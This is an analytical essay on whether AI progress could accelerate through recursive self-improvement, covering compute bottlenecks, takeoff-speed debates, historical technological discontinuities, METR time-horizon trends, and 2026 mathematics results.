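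The answers differ because the price of a calculation fell while the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The data cannot show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most labs' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio was the same every year, but nobody has shown that it was.

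Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of computing power. Better software reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early and learn more from each result. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so large experiments may not always be necessary.

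However, the gains from more careful planning are limited. If half of a lab's experiments are wasted, avoiding all the waste doubles the number of useful ones, but the lab can't repeat that gain. More efficient training doesn't help if the lab's main models keep growing and only experiments of nearly the same size are informative. The dispute therefore depends mostly on how well small tests predict large ones. Khatri's team found that a method that looks better in a small test can do worse in a large one.

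Training time is another possible bottleneck, since a large run can take three months or more. Labs could use some of their efficiency gains to make runs shorter. If the first run took two months and each later run took 25% less time than the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. With a reduction of only 10% each time, they would fit into 20 months. But efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the model, so progress would accelerate less.

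### Why efficiency and capability both matter

In the basic model, AI can do all the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops this assumption and separates improvements in capability from improvements in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

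Acceleration can continue only if AI both becomes more efficient and can do more kinds of task. If AI becomes far more efficient but people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, the lab has to wait for people. The same chips have to cover more work if AI can do more kinds of task but becomes no more efficient. Tadepalli therefore calculates a separate version of r for each kind of improvement, and both have to be above 1 for acceleration to continue.

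The value for efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research staff:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

These are continuous growth rates, equivalent to AI becoming about 2.5 times as efficient each year while staff numbers grew about 2.4-fold. The value for capability is 3.45, and it depends mainly on how fast time horizons have grown, how much of that growth came from software, and how research work is divided between short and long tasks.

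Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both versions of r were above 1 in 49% of them. As Tadepalli stresses, this is not a 49% probability of an explosion, because the result depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress also contributed more to the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

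Other measurements of efficiency would give very different values. The sixfold yearly gain that Ho's team found would raise the value for efficiency from 1.07 to 2.1, while the 1.57-fold gain that Patel and Han found would lower it to 0.5. Both gains are in the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on the compute needed for inference. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so progress could stall even if both versions of r were above 1.

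### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement can keep machine intelligence growing faster and faster until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he considers this an extraordinary claim that needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have given.

One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

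A reader of the summary replied that progress can accelerate even if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, as long as research output grows faster than the difficulty. The feedback model already includes Thorstad's point, since any β above zero means improvements get harder to find. The drug figures don't show whether r is below 1 for AI, because better drugs don't add chemists in the way that better AI software adds AI researchers.

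Thorstad also argues that a process can go no faster than its slowest part, and that some parts have little room for improvement. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues note that if a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double the program's speed. They expect such limits to produce growth spurts. AI would quickly improve the parts it is good at, and progress would then slow until AI could improve the others.

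His physical constraints, such as the cost of chip factories and the size of transistors, are less relevant here. They limit how fast hardware can improve, but the software loop is assumed to run on hardware that doesn't improve at all.

Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher David Chalmers is more convincing. Chalmers argued that small differences in design ability can have huge results, since Alan Turing helped create the computer and an average person of his time did not. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so it is weak evidence about whether growth can continue through many rounds of improvement.

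Another reader asked why growth would have to be sustained. The answer was that a brief acceleration might resemble the growth of the world's population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a complete break with the past. That is a fair defence of Thorstad's paper, but the argument about start-ups requires only several years' worth of progress within about one year, and a brief acceleration could be enough for that.

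### What AI companies have measured

Anthropic has published the most detailed measure of how much AI research is done by AI. Its staff sorted the company's research and development work into 378 categories, weighted each category by the time people spent on it, and had Claude models rate how far AI had automated each one. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

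This shows how work is divided between people and AI, but not how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at their usual speed, research would be 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the remaining work and can try ideas that nobody would have had time for. It could be smaller if people spend much of their time checking Claude's work or waiting for experiments. By the same calculation, a share of 90% would make research ten times as fast, so the rapid rise in Claude's share is more important than its current level.

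The ratings are also open to doubt because Anthropic's own models produced them. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, but that figure is even harder to interpret because writing code is only part of research, and people may still decide what the code should do.

Google DeepMind looked at the results of research as well as the work that went into it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that the lab found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, and the lab attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

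An index like this can show whether progress has accelerated overall, but not why. A steady trend might mean AI contributes little, or that its help has made up for the fact that improvements are getting harder to find. The straight line could also become a curve on a different scale, as with Elo ratings.

A few weeks later, the lab's chief sounded more confident when he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). His remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, since AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster than before. But it is weaker evidence than the index because he gave no measurement of the effect.

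Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much engineers say AI speeds up their work, the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising recently. By this rough estimate, AI already speeds up AI research, but not by enough to sustain the acceleration.

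A better estimate would require knowing how labs divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI that does research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute labs use to run AI for their own research.

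## Whether AI progress comes in jumps or along steady trends

AI's ability to complete long software tasks has risen along a steep but fairly steady trend. In another skill, the best-measured recent jump put one model about seven months ahead of the trend. Gradual gains in ability can also produce a sudden burst of results, like the one in mathematics, where people and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems within six months.

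### How to measure a jump

Before 1919, the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by liner, at about 26 knots. That year, two British airmen flew a modified bomber across without stopping, at an average of 106 knots. AI Impacts (2015) calculated that this discontinuity was worth 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. For a trend that rises in a straight line, the formula is:

discontinuity in years = (new value − value expected from the trend) / earlier progress per year

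The aeroplane was faster than the liners by about 80 knots, so a jump of 351 years implies that speeds had been rising by about 0.23 knots a year. For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values.

The measured size of a jump depends heavily on which curve the analyst extends. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts it around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the Royal Navy's largest warships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

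A record can also jump when the underlying technology has improved gradually. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but none could set the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles. That happened in 1919, so the record reflected sixteen years of improvement all at once.

### Large jumps in other technologies

For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers studied 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. They had offered a bounty for promising examples, so they chose many trends because somebody already suspected a jump. They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were worth at least a century. Many of these came from short or noisy records. Only ten events produced a jump of a century or more that clearly broke with the earlier trend. Six of them were:

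| Event | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 metres | 62.5 metres |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message | Over a week | 16 hours for 98 words |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Greatest altitude reached | About 1.6 km | About 40 km |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power compared with the same weight of TNT | Up to 2 times | About 4,500 times |
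| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Delivery time from Moscow to New York | About 14 hours | About 24 minutes |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature without electrical resistance | About 30 kelvin | Over 90 kelvin |

The others were the *Great Eastern*, the flight of 1919, a second telegraph cable and the George Washington Bridge in New York.

Jumps were most common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Some of the results were not very useful. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Even nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. A rich builder can push one feature far ahead of its trend without a similar gain in value for money, and a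 large firm could do this with the size of a training run.

Nuclear weapons are the nearest parallel to the start-up story. By the time physicists understood that such weapons were possible, it was already worth spending a huge amount on them. The Manhattan Project then cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives. But the project also relied on a newly discovered source of energy, so earlier neglect and the later increase in spending do not explain the whole jump.

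Jumps often came with a lasting change in a trend's growth rate. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. After the first ceramic superconductor of a new kind appeared in 1986, the record temperature for superconductivity rose from about 30 to 125 kelvin in two years.

These figures cannot give a reliable probability for AI. About 32% of the trends had a large, clear jump, but Grace treats this as an upper limit because of how the team chose the trends. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a broader list of 50 technologies and guesses that about four had such a jump, though it says even this may be too high. Each of the trends Grace's team studied had only about a one in a thousand chance of a jump per year. That probably understates the chance in a field that makes decades' worth of ordinary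 progress in a few years. Large, clear jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress in the team's trends.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a substantial jump. Chess programs improved so smoothly that one result four years ahead of the trend stood out. In image recognition, AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend.

### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

Paul Christiano argued for gradual progress in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He reasoned that developers try to make AI useful and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful system would still be valuable, so somebody would probably build that version first. If a firm could justify spending $10 billion on an AI that would transform the world, another firm could probably have justified spending $5 billion on a weaker one six months earlier.

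Profits from the weaker systems would attract competitors, who would buy chips and start larger training runs. By the time anyone found a way to build human-level AI, firms would already be using most of the compute that could have produced a sudden jump.

Christiano expects progress to be fast by ordinary standards. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period, which takes growth of about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

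Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a slightly worse version can exist and still have almost no effect on the world. He gave the example of chimpanzees, which have most of the brain design that people have but have never built even part of a nuclear power station. He also compared AI to a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 new ones, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations, but if they lead to 1,001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Engineers did build a reactor that fell just short of sustaining itself, but they built one that succeeded soon afterwards.

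Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building things, whereas engineers will make AI as general as they can, as early as they can, if generality is useful. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. He argued that fairly small changes to an ape's brain produced an animal that could do physics, so at least some designs gain a great deal from a small improvement, whatever evolution was selecting for.

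His other objection applies directly to start-ups. A slightly worse version may exist but not produce a result exciting enough to persuade a board to spend $100 million on a larger one. Competitors would then have no reason to use up the spare compute.

Christiano's account fits the present industry well. AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips before anyone has automated most mental work, and investors are paying for start-ups such as Ineffable Intelligence to rent large computing clusters. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to a method that looks so weak or strange that even these investors ignore it.

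Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, held that progress comes from many small contributions by many people and firms, so no single insight puts its owner far ahead. Suppose a hundred improvements each raise performance by 5%. Together they raise it about 130-fold, but a start-up that owns one of them is only 5% better than its competitors.

Research on language models partly supports Hanson's view. Gundlach's team found that most innovations saved little training compute, but the switch to transformers saved a great deal at large scale. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be computer copies of human brains. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is less likely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain copying. Hanson's argument about innovation does not depend on that prediction.

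### What each view predicts for a newly bought start-up

If Christiano is right, a start-up with a promising method will already have a useful product, plenty of investors, and competitors close behind. A buyer's chips might put the start-up months ahead of those competitors. On Hanson's view, the buyer gets one good component and has to combine it with many others, most of which competitors also have. The buyer's lead would be small, and it would shrink as people changed jobs and published their results.

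Yudkowsky's view allows for a much larger change. The start-up's system might look unimpressive until the buyer's compute takes it past some threshold, after which it could do things that no earlier system could do. Byrnes's brain-like AI is an extreme case of this.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor looks more like Christiano's version, since Cursor already had a popular product and models of its own. But one purchase cannot settle the question, and the kind of start-up Yudkowsky describes would attract little attention before its breakthrough.

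### Time horizons

The time horizon is the most widely used measure of general progress. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimates it by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

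A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the rate before 2024 was about threefold. This acceleration resembles the changes of pace that Grace found in other technologies.

The steeper the trend, the fewer years of progress a given jump represents. If a start-up's system could suddenly do tasks that take a person a working year of 2,000 hours, about 74 times the current record, it would be about 22 months ahead at tenfold growth a year and almost four years ahead at threefold growth. To be 20 years ahead of the present trend, it would have to do tasks that would take a person far longer than the age of the universe. A jump of decades is therefore practically impossible on this measure unless progress first slows down.

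The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current rate, an error that large would move the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people.

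The trend also covers only some kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly found faster progress on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth.

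Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compared estimates based on METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that the gap was growing.

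His estimates depend on converting scores from a general index into time horizons, and some tasks inside a company may be impossible for anyone. But his argument is a serious problem for the view that an AI with a 27-hour horizon can do any 27-hour job. It also means that a start-up could make a jump that no current chart would show, if its method made AI's judgement and reliability as good as AI's programming.

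### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

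Some critics had seen no such jump, partly because they were looking at a different version of the model. Anthropic's early version was about as good as GPT-5.5, but the one it shared in April was much stronger. Several of the older tests were also too easy to show differences between the best models.

The evidence is less clear for finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may simply have searched much harder. In curl, a heavily inspected piece of internet software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

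Tests by the UK AI Security Institute are consistent with such a moderate jump. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

More compute may explain much of the jump. *Claude Mythos #3* argues that Mythos Preview was on trend given its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that developers' renewed ability to make models larger was itself a break in the trend. If so, Mythos Preview is an example of the gain a buyer would hope for from giving a start-up more compute, though the gain was equal to months of progress and was clearest in one skill.

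In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that anyone can say whether a new model is a big leap, because AI ability has no natural unit like the degree Celsius. Measuring the leap in years of progress only partly solves this problem, because analysts have to extend the earlier trend, and its shape can depend on the scale they choose. They can avoid the problem completely by waiting to see how long competitors take to catch up. For example, shipbuilders took about 40 years to build anything larger than the *Great Eastern*, and that figure is the same on any scale of size.

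### Open problems in mathematics

The strongest recent case for a jump comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four, and at that pace 32 solutions would have taken eight years.

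OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on one day in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in compute. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected first responses from mathematicians, including Tim Santens, who called a result related to the Riemann hypothesis something he had "thought was complete science fiction".

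Steady gains in an AI system's ability can produce a sudden rise in the number of famous mathematics problems it solves. Suppose most of these problems need a skill level between 100 and 110. A system that starts at zero and gains five levels a year will solve almost none of them for 20 years, then most of them in the next two. Open problems probably cluster like this, because people have already solved the easier ones and the hopelessly hard ones seldom become famous. The system can also work through a backlog that took mathematicians decades to build up, which gives a one-time burst of solutions.

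People who followed the models' ability had some warning. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Grace similarly argues that someone who watched rockets improve faster than aeroplanes could have predicted that intercontinental missiles would sharply cut delivery times once rockets had enough range.

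Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The AI results would be easier to dismiss if they were mainly counterexamples, which can disprove a conjecture without much theory.

Mathematics therefore supports part of each side's case. Christiano expected weaker systems to come first, and they did. Yudkowsky expected that weaker systems might have little effect until they passed a threshold, and AI solved few famous problems until 2026. A start-up whose system was near such a threshold could get strikingly better results from a modest increase in compute. However, a computer can check answers in mathematics, and a finished proof needs no factory, customers or legal approval. The same gain in ability would probably affect most of the economy more slowly.

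### What outsiders can see

Outsiders usually judge progress by the models that companies release, so the timing of releases can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose the time horizons of a lab's models grow tenfold a year. If the lab releases a model every month, each one has a time horizon about 1.2 times as long as the last. If it releases nothing for nine months, the next model's time horizon is about 5.6 times as long. That looks like a leap to people who compare the model only with the previous release, even though it fits the earlier trend.

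A change in how long a lab waits to release its models can look like a jump in progress. If a lab had always released its models nine months after finishing them and then released its newest one immediately, that model would appear nine months ahead of the public trend, even if the lab's research had continued at its usual pace. A seven-month lead on a public chart is therefore not enough to show that a lab's research suddenly improved.

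Such delays matter because the leading labs have stronger models than the public can use. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with internal Claude models. METR's latest time horizons cover only public models.

METR studied how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main estimate, which is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers, so outsiders cannot check much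 of the reasoning.

A large firm that bought a start-up could keep its progress secret in the same way. If the firm spent two years improving the method before releasing a finished system, the public would see a sudden breakthrough whether the work had advanced steadily or in jumps.

### Long forecasts and what happened

Early in 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, a researcher predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts that within a month this already seemed much too low. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, not far above the forecast, though the comparison is imperfect because METR had introduced harder tasks in the meantime. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as developers ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning, but METR's data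 show no slowdown yet.

Forecasters expect broader milestones much later. The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). If AI does outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, the median expert expects that to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Someone who thinks there is a high chance that this will never happen could still have answered 2047.

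The word "every" makes the milestone very demanding. Suppose there were 100 such occupations, and AI had a 97% chance of passing the test in each one by 2040. If the chances were independent, its chance of passing in all of them would be only about 5%. They are not independent, since a better model usually improves at many jobs at once. But a single difficult occupation could still delay the milestone for years after AI had taken over most research and programming. The medians are therefore compatible with very large changes well before 2047.

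The panel also answered before most of the mathematical results of 2026, which may have changed some minds. If the milestone came in 2030, it would be 20 years earlier than the median expert expected. Steady progress along a steep trend could produce that surprise without a 20-year discontinuity, if the experts had expected the trend to flatten or the last few occupations to take much longer.
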